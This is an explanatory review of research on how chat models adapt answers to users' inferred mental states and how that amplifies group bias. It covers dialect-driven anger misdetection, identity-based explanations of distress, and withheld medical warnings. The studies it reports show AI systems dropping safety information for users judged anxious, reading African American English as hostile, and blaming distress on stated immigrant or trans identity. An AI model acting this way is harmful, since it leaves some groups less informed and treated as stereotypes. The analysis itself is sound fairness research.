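# How adapting to a user's inferred state of mind can amplify bias in language models

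## How a guess about the user's mind can lead to unfair treatment

Chat systems built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, tailor their answers to the person asking. Sometimes they follow an explicit instruction, such as to be brief or skip the basics. At other times they rely on an inferred mental state, which is what the system takes a user to feel, know, believe or want, based on the conversation or stored information. Adaptation is a change in an answer's content, tone or detail based on such an inference. It often helps people, but it can also leave some worse off than others, either because the inference relies on a social stereotype or because the system acts on it differently for different groups.

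For example, two people might ask a system whether they can take ibuprofen while on lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. One apologizes for asking and mentions having worried about it all evening. The other quotes a recent kidney function result. The system infers that the first user is anxious, and replies that an occasional tablet is unlikely to do harm and that a pharmacist can settle any doubts. It infers that the second is an expert, and explains that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and that the two together can strain the kidneys. Each answer is defensible on its own, but the worried user isn't told about the risk to the kidneys and may be the one who needs to know.

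### Theory of mind without a claim about consciousness

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people think and feel. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) traces the term to a 1978 paper on chimpanzees by David Premack and Guy Woodruff. For a language model, the term describes performance, so a model shows some theory of mind if its output fits what a person believes or wants, including when the person is mistaken. Fairness to users does not depend on whether the model experiences anything.

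Researchers usually test a model's ability to infer someone's state of mind with short stories. A character leaves something in one place, the situation changes, and the model has to predict what the character now believes. Recent models do well at this. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 93.5% on the belief questions of one such test, BigToM, against 52.0% for the older GPT-4o-mini. A scenario counted as correct only if the model got both versions right, the one in which the character notices the change and the one in which the character misses it. A high score on stories does not necessarily carry over to users, because a conversation has no answer key showing what the user really feels.

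In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) distinguished two ways a chat system that could infer a user's state of mind might adapt to it. The system may change its tone, becoming more sympathetic towards someone who seems distressed, or it may change its content, by simplifying an explanation or leaving out what the user seems to know already. Good teachers adapt in both ways, but Street warned that giving people different responses to the same query could lead to "informational inequality" and discrimination against some groups. Changes of content carry most of that danger, because they can remove facts that a change of tone would leave in place, and the user usually can't tell what is missing.

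Street also pointed out that people misread one another even when they can see faces and hear voices, and that a model has less information when it works from text. At the time, it was unclear whether, or how much, deployed systems adapted to users' perceived mental states, and Street called for research to find out.

### From a cue to an effect

Any harm comes about in four steps. First, the input contains a cue, which is any feature from which a trait or mental state may be inferred, such as an apology, a technical term, a spelling or a dialect. Second, the system infers a mental state from the cue. Third, the inferred state changes which response the system chooses. Fourth, the response affects the user, for example by including or omitting information about the kidneys.

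Evidence that a model makes a particular guess about a user's mind does not show that the guess changes how it treats the user. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers gave a model antisocial training and then had it describe the user before each reply. By the researchers' exploratory word list, 36% of its descriptions involved manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage, against 8% or less for the comparison models. It was also more likely to assume that users wanted validation rather than objectivity. Yet it was no more sycophantic than the comparison models, meaning that it was no more inclined to tell users what they seemed to want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candid judgment.

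*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) also reports that information about a user's state of mind had little effect on models' answers. Its example is a student, John, who writes a panicked email asking for help one day and a confident one another day. A good professor would reassure the panicking John before answering his question. The researchers asked three language models value-laden questions, supplying six different psychological profiles, and the answers were nearly the same whichever profile a model had. If this held for all models and questions, adaptation to momentary states would be too weak to cause much unfairness. Three models and one type of question are too few to establish that, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every inference about a user affects the answer.

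When a model's guess about a user's state of mind affects its answer, bias can enter in more than one place, most simply through a wrong guess. If the model mistakes plain speech for anxiety, or a dialect for anger, more often in one group than in another, members of that group will more often get answers suited to a state of mind they aren't in. This would happen even if the model treated users it judged to be anxious the same way in every group.

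Responses can also differ when the system infers everyone's state of mind equally well. For example, it might correctly recognize that two users are anxious but, because of a difference in age or gender, give one the full explanation and send the other to a pharmacist. Training could cause this unintentionally. Developers often train chat systems with reward models, which score candidate answers. Harry and colleagues found that reward models scored identical answers differently depending on the user's profile. One model raised its scores most for the same vulnerable user for whom another lowered them most. A chat system trained on such scores could give vulnerable users more or less help than others, depending on which reward model its developer chose.

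A correct inference can also lead to unfair treatment if it changes something it shouldn't. When the user really is worried, the system should phrase the kidney warning kindly but still include it. If anxiety is more common in one group, or if its members express it more openly, dropping warnings for anxious people will produce a group gap (a difference in outcome between two groups of users), even though the system has misjudged no one. This is the hardest of these faults to catch, because checking the accuracy of the inferences would not reveal it.

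### How a trait becomes evidence for a state

Age, class and ethnicity are traits, which persist from one conversation to the next. Mental states such as anger, confusion and the wish for reassurance can pass within minutes. Knowledge changes more slowly but varies by subject; a lawyer, for example, may know nothing about kidneys. A system can adapt to a trait directly, as when it suggests different films to younger and older users. Adapting to traits that the user never stated, but that the system infers from cues such as dialect, hobbies or topic, is called implicit personalization.

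The route to unfair treatment is often indirect, with the system using a trait such as age as evidence of the user's state of mind. Suppose a system has learned to expect that 30% of older users and 10% of younger ones are confused about their medicines. It receives a vague message of a type that confused people send twice as often as others. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the same message implies about a 46% chance of confusion for an older user and 18% for a younger one. If the system simplifies its answer whenever the chance exceeds 40%, it will do so for every older sender of this message and no younger one.

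These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real problem that remains even when the model's expectation about a group is accurate. More than half of the older people who sent that message were not confused. If the expectation is only a stereotype, an even larger share of the simplified answers will go to people who didn't need them. In both cases, the model relies partly on a person's group when it should rely on evidence about that person.

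A single message may reveal little about a person's lasting traits. Harry and colleagues collected 5,001 posts by 1,667 users of the discussion site Reddit, three per person, each from a different community, and used software to score every post on 26 psychological scales. They modeled each score as the sum of a stable trait, a momentary state and measurement error. Stable differences between people accounted for only about 27% of the variation. The researchers attribute the remaining 73% to states, but their calculation does not separate states from error, and the error may be large, because the two scoring methods they used correlated at just 0.06 on a typical scale. They reply that noise would not have produced such similar figures across all 26 scales. Even so, the true share for states must be below 73% by an unknown amount. The study still shows that the same person comes across quite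 differently from one setting to another, so a stored profile could mistake one bad evening for an anxious personality.

### What amplification means

A group gap on its own does not show that adaptation is to blame. Amplification is the gap with adaptation minus the gap without it:

amplification = (A − B with adaptation) − (A − B without adaptation)

A and B are the average outcomes in the two groups, such as the percentage of users whom the system tells about the kidney risk, and A is the group that fares better to begin with. Suppose the figures are 90% and 86% when the system answers everyone alike, and 96% and 82% when it adapts. The gap grows from 4 points to 14, so the amplification is 10 points. If there was no gap to begin with, adaptation has created one. The measure can also be positive when both groups gain. If the figures under adaptation were 98% and 90%, both groups would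 be better informed, but the gap would still have doubled. The difference alone can't settle whether that is an injustice or an improvement, so the underlying percentages matter too.

A gap between groups can also grow during a conversation, and this growth is measured separately, as the gap at a later turn minus the gap at the first turn. One reason to expect growth is that inferences about a user's characteristics may become more accurate as the conversation goes on, as they did in research Nguyen reports. A user who receives simplified answers may also ask simpler follow-up questions, which then act as new cues. But gaps can widen for other reasons, such as one group bringing longer and harder problems. To attribute the growth to adaptation, a researcher has to follow the same conversations with and without adaptation.

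Amplification also differs from merely repeating a bias in the training data. If the medical texts in that data describe heart attacks mainly as men experience them, the model may describe women's symptoms poorly to everyone who asks. This bias is dangerous, but it does not depend on who the user is. It might still produce a gap between groups if women ask about women's symptoms more often. The topic would then be a proxy, meaning a feature that varies with group membership and can produce a gap without any inference about the group. The same gap appears with adaptation switched off, so the subtraction removes it.

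*MIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes implicit bias as a failure of theory of mind, in which a model substitutes a group's supposed traits for evidence about the person. The description is apt, but the test measured association between groups and words. In one task, a model had to divide ten words, five favorable and five unfavorable, between two groups. The score can range from −1 to +1 and is positive when favorable words go to the group the researchers classed as advantaged. Across eight models, average scores for competence and morality were mostly near zero. Those for sociability ranged from 0.18 to 0.42, meaning that words like "outgoing" tended to go to the advantaged group and words like "reserved" to the other.

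In the other task, the models wrote a sentence after thinking of a group, then labeled the sentence comedy or tragedy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose comedy for 77.7% of the sentences about advantaged groups and 78.0% of those about disadvantaged groups, which is practically no gap, but Li and colleagues read the first figure as a sign of favor towards advantaged groups. MIST shows that some models hold associations that could lead to a skewed inference. It involves no user and no request for help, so it cannot show that anyone gets a worse answer.

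### Three standards of fair treatment, and a way to test one of them

Deciding whether a gap is unfair requires a standard, and there are at least three. Under the first, users should get the same answer whenever their identity is irrelevant to the question. Under the second, people in each group should come away with correct information equally often. Under the third, the system should make the same accommodations for people who state the same need, for example by saying that they are frightened or asking for plain language.

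A counterfactual test checks whether a cue about the user, or an identity the user states, changes a model's answer. The researcher writes two versions of a request that differ only in that detail, such as a name, a dialect or a line about the user's job. The researcher runs each version many times, because answers to the same prompt can vary by chance, and then compares the answers for accuracy, refusals, length or tone. A difference larger than chance would produce shows that the detail changed the answer.

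This test does not show why a model's answers change with a cue such as a name or dialect. A name may suggest ethnicity, class and age at once. A model could respond differently to a dialect because it inferred that the writer was angry or had little schooling, or because it handles the dialect badly and inferred nothing about the writer. To establish that a cue affects the answer through an inferred mental state, a researcher has to measure the inference or alter it directly. Some cues should also change the answer. A user who says "I'm pregnant" should get different advice about ibuprofen, and a model that ignored this would pass the test despite giving bad advice.

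Giving everyone the same answer, achieving equal accuracy and respecting stated needs can conflict, and there is no general way to do all three. Suppose the system gives everyone the same careful paragraph about ibuprofen and lisinopril, and 90% of fluent English readers work out correctly what to do, but only 70% of people still learning the language do. An experiment that scored only the text of the answers would miss this gap. The system could narrow it by guessing from the phrasing who is a learner and simplifying the answer for them, but it would then be treating people differently because of a guess about identity, and a foreign pharmacist who makes grammar mistakes would get the simplified version. It could instead simplify only when users ask for plain language, which respects stated needs but doesn't help people who are reluctant to ask. Offering both versions to everyone would ease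 the conflict in this case, though it would make the answer longer.

### Products that act on these inferences

Commercial chat systems already use stored information about their users to adapt answers. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late October 2026, ChatGPT can personalize answers using past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, a user's files and connected apps such as Gmail. These stored details form part of a user model, which is the information about the user that a language model holds, in its internal activity or in a stored profile, and can use when answering. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the current design, explains that a background process builds the memory from many conversations without waiting for the user to ask. In the announcement's example, a question about underwater flash photography, ChatGPT gave a general checklist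 without memory but named the user's own camera and the part to buy when it had memory. Google's Gemini also keeps memories, and Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini's new Memory summary shows what it remembers about you* describes a page where users can read and change them.

Safety features come much closer to judging a user's state of mind than remembering a camera does. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the system to pick up subtle or gradually emerging signs of suicide risk, self-harm or intent to harm others. ChatGPT can then calm the exchange, withhold harmful details or steer the user towards help. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" that carry such signs from one chat to another for a limited time. Switching off memory does not stop these limited safety uses. An inferred state of mind can also have consequences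 well beyond the wording of an answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative, whom the company may notify after automated systems and trained reviewers have detected a concern.

Anthropic described a comparable safeguard in December 2025. A small model scans Claude.ai conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a banner with sources of help appears when it detects them. The company was also developing a detector to infer from subtle conversational cues that a user might be under 18.

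The case for these features is strong. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, and a system that ignored indirect signs would fail many of them. OpenAI reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, and that users had no meaningful preference either way in ordinary chats. But these results combine all test conversations, so they don't show whether the system misses distress, or wrongly detects it, more often in people who express it in less familiar ways.

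Developers can also train models directly to infer mental states. Ordinary training data contain few answers by someone who knows what the user has left unsaid, so Mind2Dialogue, which Wang and colleagues presented in September 2026, simulates the users. One language model plays a person with a fixed background and a changing record of moods, concerns and goals. An assistant called the Oracle reads that record and writes a well-informed reply. A student model then learns to produce the Oracle's replies from the visible conversation alone. After training on 8,244 examples, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 23.4% to 56.8% on a test of following users' preferences, and from 31.0% to 44.0% on the BigToM belief questions. Another model, OLMo-3-7B, got better at following preferences but worse at the belief questions.

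The student never sees the hidden record, so the best it can do under the training objective is learn an average of the Oracle's replies over all the states that accompany a given conversation in the data. If the simulator assigns low confidence or little knowledge more often to users with a certain background, and that background shows in how they write, the student will learn to answer users who write that way as though they had low confidence or little knowledge. This could happen even if no one labeled users by group. Whether it does is unknown. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simulated personas and states can encode stereotypes, but they did not evaluate demographic bias. Their human reviewers passed 98% of a sample of the conversations, but they checked for coherence, relevance and consistency with the persona, and a stereotyped character can meet all three criteria.

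## Reading anger into African American English

Wrongly detecting anger in a user is a serious mistake, because people become wary of someone they think is angry. A long-standing American stereotype casts Black people as angry. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested whether automatic emotion detection repeats this stereotype when the only cue is how a person writes. They compared African American English with General American English. African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. General American English is the variety that dominates American media and universities, and it has no marked ethnic or regional features.

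### A dialect score and 875 labeled tweets

Dorn and colleagues started with 5.8 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014, and kept 2.7 million after dropping very short tweets and those with links. Software scored each tweet for dialect density, or how strongly it showed features of African American English. These included "be" for a habit ("I be out every Friday"), "done" for a completed action ("she done left already") and a missing form of "to be" ("she a nurse"). Two of the features, the n-word and compounds such as "random-ass", involved profanity. The software scaled every feature from 0 to 1 and took the average. Scores were higher in neighborhoods with a larger share of African American residents, with a correlation of 0.68 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so the measure seems to track the dialect reasonably well.

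The researchers then took 875 tweets, about half of them dialect-heavy, and had 12 people rate how strongly each tweet expressed seven emotions. Three of the 12, called in-group annotators, were African American speakers of the dialect. They alone decided the labels for the dialect-heavy tweets, because earlier research had found that outsiders often misread Black people's emotions, for example by mistaking an ambiguous expression for anger. The labels for the other tweets came from the whole panel.

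### Emotion classifiers and chat models

The main result concerns the false-positive rate for anger. Of the tweets that the annotators did not consider angry, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, labeled as angry 25% of those in General American English and 60% of the dialect-heavy ones.

SpanEmo uses BERT, an older type of language model, and only labels emotions in text. Dorn and colleagues also tested a similar classifier, RoBERTa-GoEmotions, and a simple list of emotion words, the NRC lexicon. They prompted four chat models to label the tweets as well: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and Latimer, a version of GPT with extra training on folk tales, oral histories and community publications. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a system's labels that are right with the share of the emotions it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

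| System | Type | F1, all emotions | False-positive rate for anger, all tweets | Dialect rate divided by General American rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | Emotion classifier | 0.45 | 37% | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa-GoEmotions | Emotion classifier | 0.46 | 15% | 2.3 |
| NRC lexicon | Word list | 0.18 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chat model | 0.59 | 12% | 2.8 |
| Latimer | Chat model | 0.56 | 11% | 2.6 |
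| Llama 3.1 | Chat model | 0.20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | Chat model | 0.15 | – | – |

Dorn and colleagues compared error rates by dialect only for the four strongest systems. The other three systems' labels agreed with human labels barely more often than chance, so comparing their error rates would have meant little.

GPT-4o-mini had the largest ratio, but it made far fewer mistakes than SpanEmo. Its figures imply false-positive rates of very roughly 7% on General American English and 20% on the dialect, a gap of about 13 percentage points, compared with 35 for SpanEmo. Latimer's extra training may have helped slightly, but the difference between ratios of 2.8 and 2.6 could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. All four chat models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than those in use at the end of 2026, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

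The 60% for SpanEmo also depends on the threshold the researchers chose. SpanEmo scores how likely each emotion is to be present, and they counted anger as present at 0.05 or above. At this low threshold, SpanEmo detected 91% of the angry tweets but also flagged many that weren't angry. A stricter threshold would lower both rates, and the gap between them could shrink or grow. GPT-4o-mini named the emotions directly, so the threshold can't explain its ratio.

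GPT-4o-mini also missed joy in dialect-heavy tweets four times as often as in the other tweets. A chat system with the same weakness would tend to misread users who write in African American English as hostile and miss when they were pleased.

### Swearing, dialect and neighborhood

Dorn and colleagues used regressions, which estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed, to find out which features of the dialect went with which labels. The n-word had an average coefficient of 0.17 for the in-group annotators, 0.29 for the outsiders and 0.20 for the four strongest systems. For the "-ass" compounds, the figures were 0.17, 0.21 and 0.24. So the systems relied on profanity somewhat more than the in-group annotators did, although the difference for the n-word is slight. Fluent readers know that both features can be friendly or merely emphatic.

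Because these two features also count towards the dialect score, dialect-heavy tweets will tend to contain more profanity. Part of the gap in false positives may therefore arise because a system labels swearing as anger no matter who is writing. Swearing would then be a proxy, and the system could wrongly label dialect speakers' tweets as angry more often without any information about the writers' race.

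Comparing tweets with the same meaning avoids some of this problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each paired with a standard English version written by a crowdworker. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B all rated the dialect versions as more aggressive and ruder. Across the 12 traits tested, most differences were small to moderate when a model rated one tweet at a time, and they were generally larger when it rated both versions together. The results for single tweets are more relevant to chat, where a system normally answers one person. The models rated the text, not the writer's feelings, and the crowdworkers may have removed some of the swearing along with the dialect. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute the whole anger gap to the tweets' topics.

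Dorn and colleagues also found that the systems detected more anger in city neighborhoods with a larger share of African American residents, with a median correlation of 0.27. For White residents the correlation was −0.51. A correlation of 0.27 means that the share of African American residents accounts for about 7% of the variation in detected anger. These figures exclude GPT-4o-mini and Latimer, which the researchers ran on only 2,500 tweets, but include Llama 3.1 and the small DeepSeek model, whose labels were poor. Nobody checked these millions of labels by hand, so the correlation cannot distinguish mistaken detections of anger from real anger, which may also vary between neighborhoods. Still, anyone using these tools to map the city's mood would tend to find more anger in Black neighborhoods.

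### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Models can also associate an emotion with a group when given only the group's name, with no writing by its members. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write 20 short scenarios for each of 135 emotions without naming the emotion. They then asked the largest Llama 3.1 model to identify the emotion in each scenario while speaking as a member of a particular group, for example "As an Asian person, I think...". Without a persona, the model assigned 87.1% of the scenarios to the correct one of six broad categories.

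With an Asian persona, Llama often labeled fear, anger and sadness as shame. With a Hindu persona, it tended to choose guilt, and with a physically disabled persona, it answered "frustration" for 26.5% of scenarios. It mistook sadness for anger more often with Black personas. When it labeled an emotion as anger, it was right about 76% of the time for two Black personas, compared with 81% for two White ones.

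In this test, Llama had to guess how an Asian or Black onlooker would name the emotion in somebody else's situation, whereas the systems in the tweet study had to judge the feelings of an unidentified writer. A model might expect an Asian onlooker to see shame everywhere and still read an Asian user's own message correctly. The persona test does have one advantage: only the stated identity changes, as in a counterfactual test, while the tweets differ in writer, subject and wording.

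It is also unclear how much of the difference is error. Okawa and colleagues gave some of the scenarios to 60 people and found that Black participants, like Llama's Black personas, were more likely to mistake fear for anger. But only 16 were Black and two were Asian, far too few to tell whether the shame pattern has any basis.

### From a false label to a different reply

None of these experiments had a system reply to a user. How much harm a false label does depends on how strongly the system reacts to it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chat system gives a guarded reply, one that is brief, formal and short on detail, to 80% of the users it labels angry and to 10% of the rest. Take only users who are not angry, and assume that the system makes the same mistakes as SpanEmo, wrongly labeling 25% of those who write General American English and 60% of those who write in the dialect.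 The shares who get a guarded reply are then:

General American English: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%

African American English: 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 10% = 52%

The gap is 24.5 points, although nobody in either group was angry. To get a general rule, let f be a group's false-positive rate, a the chance of a guarded reply after an "angry" label, and b the chance without one. A user who is not angry gets a guarded reply with probability:

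f × a + (1 − f) × b = b + f × (a − b)

Everyone faces the basic chance b, and false labels add f × (a − b). Subtracting one group's probability from the other's removes b and leaves:

gap in treatment = gap in false-positive rates × (a − b)

The strength of adaptation, a − b, is how much the label raises the probability of a guarded reply. Here it is 0.7, which gives 35 points × 0.7 = 24.5 points.

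A system that doesn't adapt ignores the label, so a equals b and the gap in treatment is zero, however badly the system reads emotion. Compared with that system, all 24.5 points in the example are amplification, even though the gap in treatment is only 70% of the gap in errors. A single step like this can never produce a gap in treatment larger than the gap in errors, because the strength of adaptation can't exceed 1. With GPT-4o-mini's gap in errors of roughly 13 points, the same policy would produce a gap in treatment of about 9. Under this rule, a developer can narrow the gap in treatment by making the system read emotion more evenly or react to it less. The rule also applies to other reactions, such as softer feedback for users who seem sad.

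The rule assumes that a label has the same consequences in both groups. If the system were harsher with dialect writers and gave a guarded reply to 90% of those it labeled angry, the share of all dialect writers who get one would rise from 52% to 58%. The rule also covers only one message. A guarded reply might annoy a calm writer so that their next message really is angry, and the gap could then grow over the conversation.

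It is uncertain whether chat models respond to the dialect like this, and some evidence suggests they don't. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-12B complete about 2,200 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Refusals rose by 7.5 percentage points when the user claimed to be a Black man rather than a White man. An instruction in African American English had no such effect, leading to 116 evasive answers, such as requests for the full prompt, compared with 95 for a plain instruction and 630 when the user claimed to be Black. Very few of the failures in any condition were refusals on policy grounds. The study tested the dialect with only one invented instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help", and a request to finish a sentence contains little that a model could read as anger. The result is still a reason not to assume that dialect alone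 makes a model less helpful.

### Whose labels count

To calculate a false-positive rate, researchers have to know which writers were not angry, and no instrument can measure that. They can ask the writers themselves or have other people judge the text, but the two methods often give different results.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labeled the emotions in their own posts. Annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the writer matched those labels with an average F1 of 0.32. Annotators who differed on at least two of these traits scored 0.28, and five language models, voting together, scored 0.40. Belonging to the writer's group helped only a little, so in-group labels are an imperfect guide to what a writer felt. The study doesn't break the results down by dialect, so it doesn't show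 that models would beat fluent readers on African American English.

Annotators can agree with one another and still misjudge what a writer feels. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) studied simulated customer-service chats. Outside annotators agreed fairly well with one another, at 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the participants' own reports was only 0.21. For anger, the two sets of labels overlapped by about 23%. The participants were playing a role and had no training in labeling, which probably lowered the agreement. In the tweet study, the in-group annotators agreed well about anger, at 0.71 on a similar scale, but this shows only that they read the tweets alike.

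The 60% figure is therefore best understood as the rate at which SpanEmo predicted anger where fluent readers saw none. Those readers' judgment is still a reasonable standard for fairness, because a person who writes to a chat system can expect it to interpret their messages about as well as other speakers of their dialect would, even if nobody can be sure what they feel.

Research on offensive language shows that the choice of annotators can change results considerably. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), African American raters called 4.5% of online comments toxic, while a control group called 7.2% toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist, though the correlation was only 0.09. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), which covered posts about eight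 social groups, members of the group discussed and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, with outsiders more often seeing toxicity.

Dorn's in-group annotators reported more anger than the outsiders did, so a reluctance to call tweets angry doesn't seem to explain the systems' poor results on the dialect. If annotators readily see anger, they label fewer borderline tweets "not angry," and a system has fewer chances to wrongly mark such tweets as angry. Using in-group annotators for the dialect-heavy tweets therefore probably made the measured gap smaller.

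Three annotators are still very few, and a single person labeled 24% of the dialect-heavy tweets. Some of the supposed false positives may be angry tweets that the annotators missed. But mislabeling would have to be very common to explain SpanEmo's result. If its true false-positive rate on the dialect were also 25%, and it caught every angry tweet, about 47% of the tweets labeled "not angry" would have to be angry to produce an apparent rate of 60%. The smaller gap for GPT-4o-mini is less certain, because fewer labeling errors could produce it. The three annotators may also share habits of reading that speakers of another age or from another city do not, and labeling more tweets would not remove that risk.

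The tweets are also 11 to 15 years older than the study. Slang has changed since then, and both the annotators and the systems may have misread expressions that were clear at the time. People write differently to followers on Twitter than to a chat system, and many speakers of the dialect switch towards standard English in some settings, so the false-positive rates could be lower in chats.

Finally, everyone judged the tweets without the surrounding conversation, which can matter a great deal. In the crisis-counseling chats that *Empath* (2026) analyzed, a model's emotion label for the person seeking help changed from one message to the next 63.9% of the time when the model could see the conversation, and 84.2% when it saw each message alone. But *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.70 from single utterances, and most of the benefit of context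 came from the previous 10 to 30 turns.

Missing context would explain the gap between dialects only if it caused more misreadings in one than in the other. This is plausible because the meaning of some expressions in African American English depends heavily on who is speaking to whom. Dorn and colleagues give the example of "You're a fool", which White readers may take as an insult but is often banter among Black speakers. A chat system that can see earlier messages might make fewer such mistakes, but the first message of a new chat can have as little context as a tweet.

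## Explaining distress by a person's identity

A system can recognize that a user is unhappy and still be wrong about the reason. Someone who writes about unpaid rent and also mentions being an immigrant might get a warm reply about how hard it is to be an immigrant. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, measured how often language models do this. They added one sentence stating an identity to posts by people in distress, then checked whether the models' replies attributed the distress to that identity.

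### One sentence added to a post

The researchers took 654 posts expressing suicidal thoughts, and 153 about loneliness or feeling unloved that didn't mention suicide, from a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts support one another. They also used 500 social media posts about self-harm from the SH-Detection collection. They dropped every post that mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status, so any link between one of these identities and the distress had to come from the model.

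They then made 16 versions of each post. Nine opened with a marginalized identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant), in sentences such as "I'm Black." Four opened with a majority identity (straight, cisgender, White or Christian), and two with "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher." The last version had no added sentence.

Each control rules out a different explanation for a changed reply. The unaltered post shows how a model explains the distress from the writer's own words. The student and teacher versions show the effect of adding any personal detail, since even an irrelevant sentence can change a model's wording. The versions with majority identities show whether a model treats every social identity as a likely source of trouble or only some. Without that comparison, a model that blamed race for the loneliness of Black and White writers alike would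 look biased against Black writers.

Six models answered every version: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model. Each answered under two system prompts, or standing instructions. One only asked for a helpful and empathetic reply, and the other was a detailed protocol that the researchers wrote with a clinician. This produced about 250,000 replies. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random variation between runs can't explain the differences.

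An AI judge, GPT-5-nano, recorded whether a model refused to engage, whether it recognized a risk of suicide, and whether its reply showed distress attribution. A reply shows distress attribution if it presumes or suggests that the writer's identity is a cause of the distress when the post doesn't say so. A text search identified crisis resources such as helpline numbers.

### Equal access to help, unequal explanations

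Under the simple prompt, a writer's stated identity made little difference to whether they got help. Refusal rates for marginalized and majority identities differed by at most 2 percentage points in all but one comparison, and no model was clearly more likely to refuse a marginalized writer. Within each model, the rates of recognizing suicide risk and providing crisis resources also differed by less than 2 points. The choice of model mattered far more, with Phi-4-mini recognizing the risk in about 50% of cases and Gemini-3.8-Flash in 96% to 98%.

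The explanations did depend on identity. On the suicidal posts from Reddit, Gemini attributed the distress to the stated identity in 4.6% of replies when that identity was marginalized and in 0.5% when it was a majority identity. On SH-Detection, the figures were 8.7% and 0.3%. Qwen's results were almost the same. GPT-4o-mini, Llama and MedGemma also attributed distress to marginalized identities more often, by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and Phi-4-mini almost never attributed distress to identity.

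The results behind these averages vary widely by identity. The table gives percentages for all six models combined under the simple prompt. The last column shows how often replies to suicidal posts offered help meant for that group, such as a helpline for trans people.

| Stated identity | Attribution, suicidal posts (Reddit) | Attribution, other distress (Reddit) | Attribution, SH-Detection | Identity-specific resource, suicidal posts (Reddit) |
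|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Trans | 3.5 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 19.0 |
| Black | 2.1 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Gay | 1.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 18.9 |
| Disabled | 1.4 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Latino | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Muslim | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 8.7 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Student | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Immigrants fared worst. Gemini attributed their distress to being an immigrant in 14% of replies on the Reddit posts and 34% on SH-Detection, yet they were among the least likely to be offered help meant for their group. Muslim writers received few such attributions and a fair number of specific resources. So the models didn't treat every marginalized identity as a source of suffering, and they could point people to specialized help without making a claim about why they were unhappy.

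Replies attributed distress to the person's identity about three times as often for lonely posts as for suicidal ones (5.8% against 1.9% across the marginalized identities). Replies to suicidal posts may offer fewer explanations because they concentrate on immediate safety, though the researchers didn't test this. Many more people tell chat systems about loneliness than about suicidal thoughts, so 5.8% is probably closer to the rate most distressed users would encounter.

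In one example, the writer had recently had surgery and was worried about the rent and a relationship. When the post opened with "I'm White," the reply listed "financial worries" among the writer's troubles. When the post opened with "I'm an immigrant," the same sentence listed "your immigration status" instead. The writer hadn't mentioned any problem with immigration status, and many immigrants are citizens. Both replies were equally kind in tone, but the second left the money problem out of its list.

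The position of the added sentence can't by itself explain rates of 14% or 34%. People don't usually open a plea for help with an irrelevant fact, so a human reader might also assume that being an immigrant had something to do with the distress. But the same reasoning applies to "I'm a student", and exams and debt are familiar sources of stress. No model attributed the distress to being a student or a teacher in more than 1.4% of replies.

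### The case that this is a harm

Goel and colleagues call the pattern compassionate othering, a term from a study of German medical students. "Othering" people means treating them as outsiders defined by one characteristic, and compassionate othering means doing so out of sympathy. In *Compassionate Othering*, Bauer, Wienke and Führer (2024) asked 124 students to finish a story about a 22-year-old with abdominal pain. In one version, the patient had fled to Germany a year earlier.

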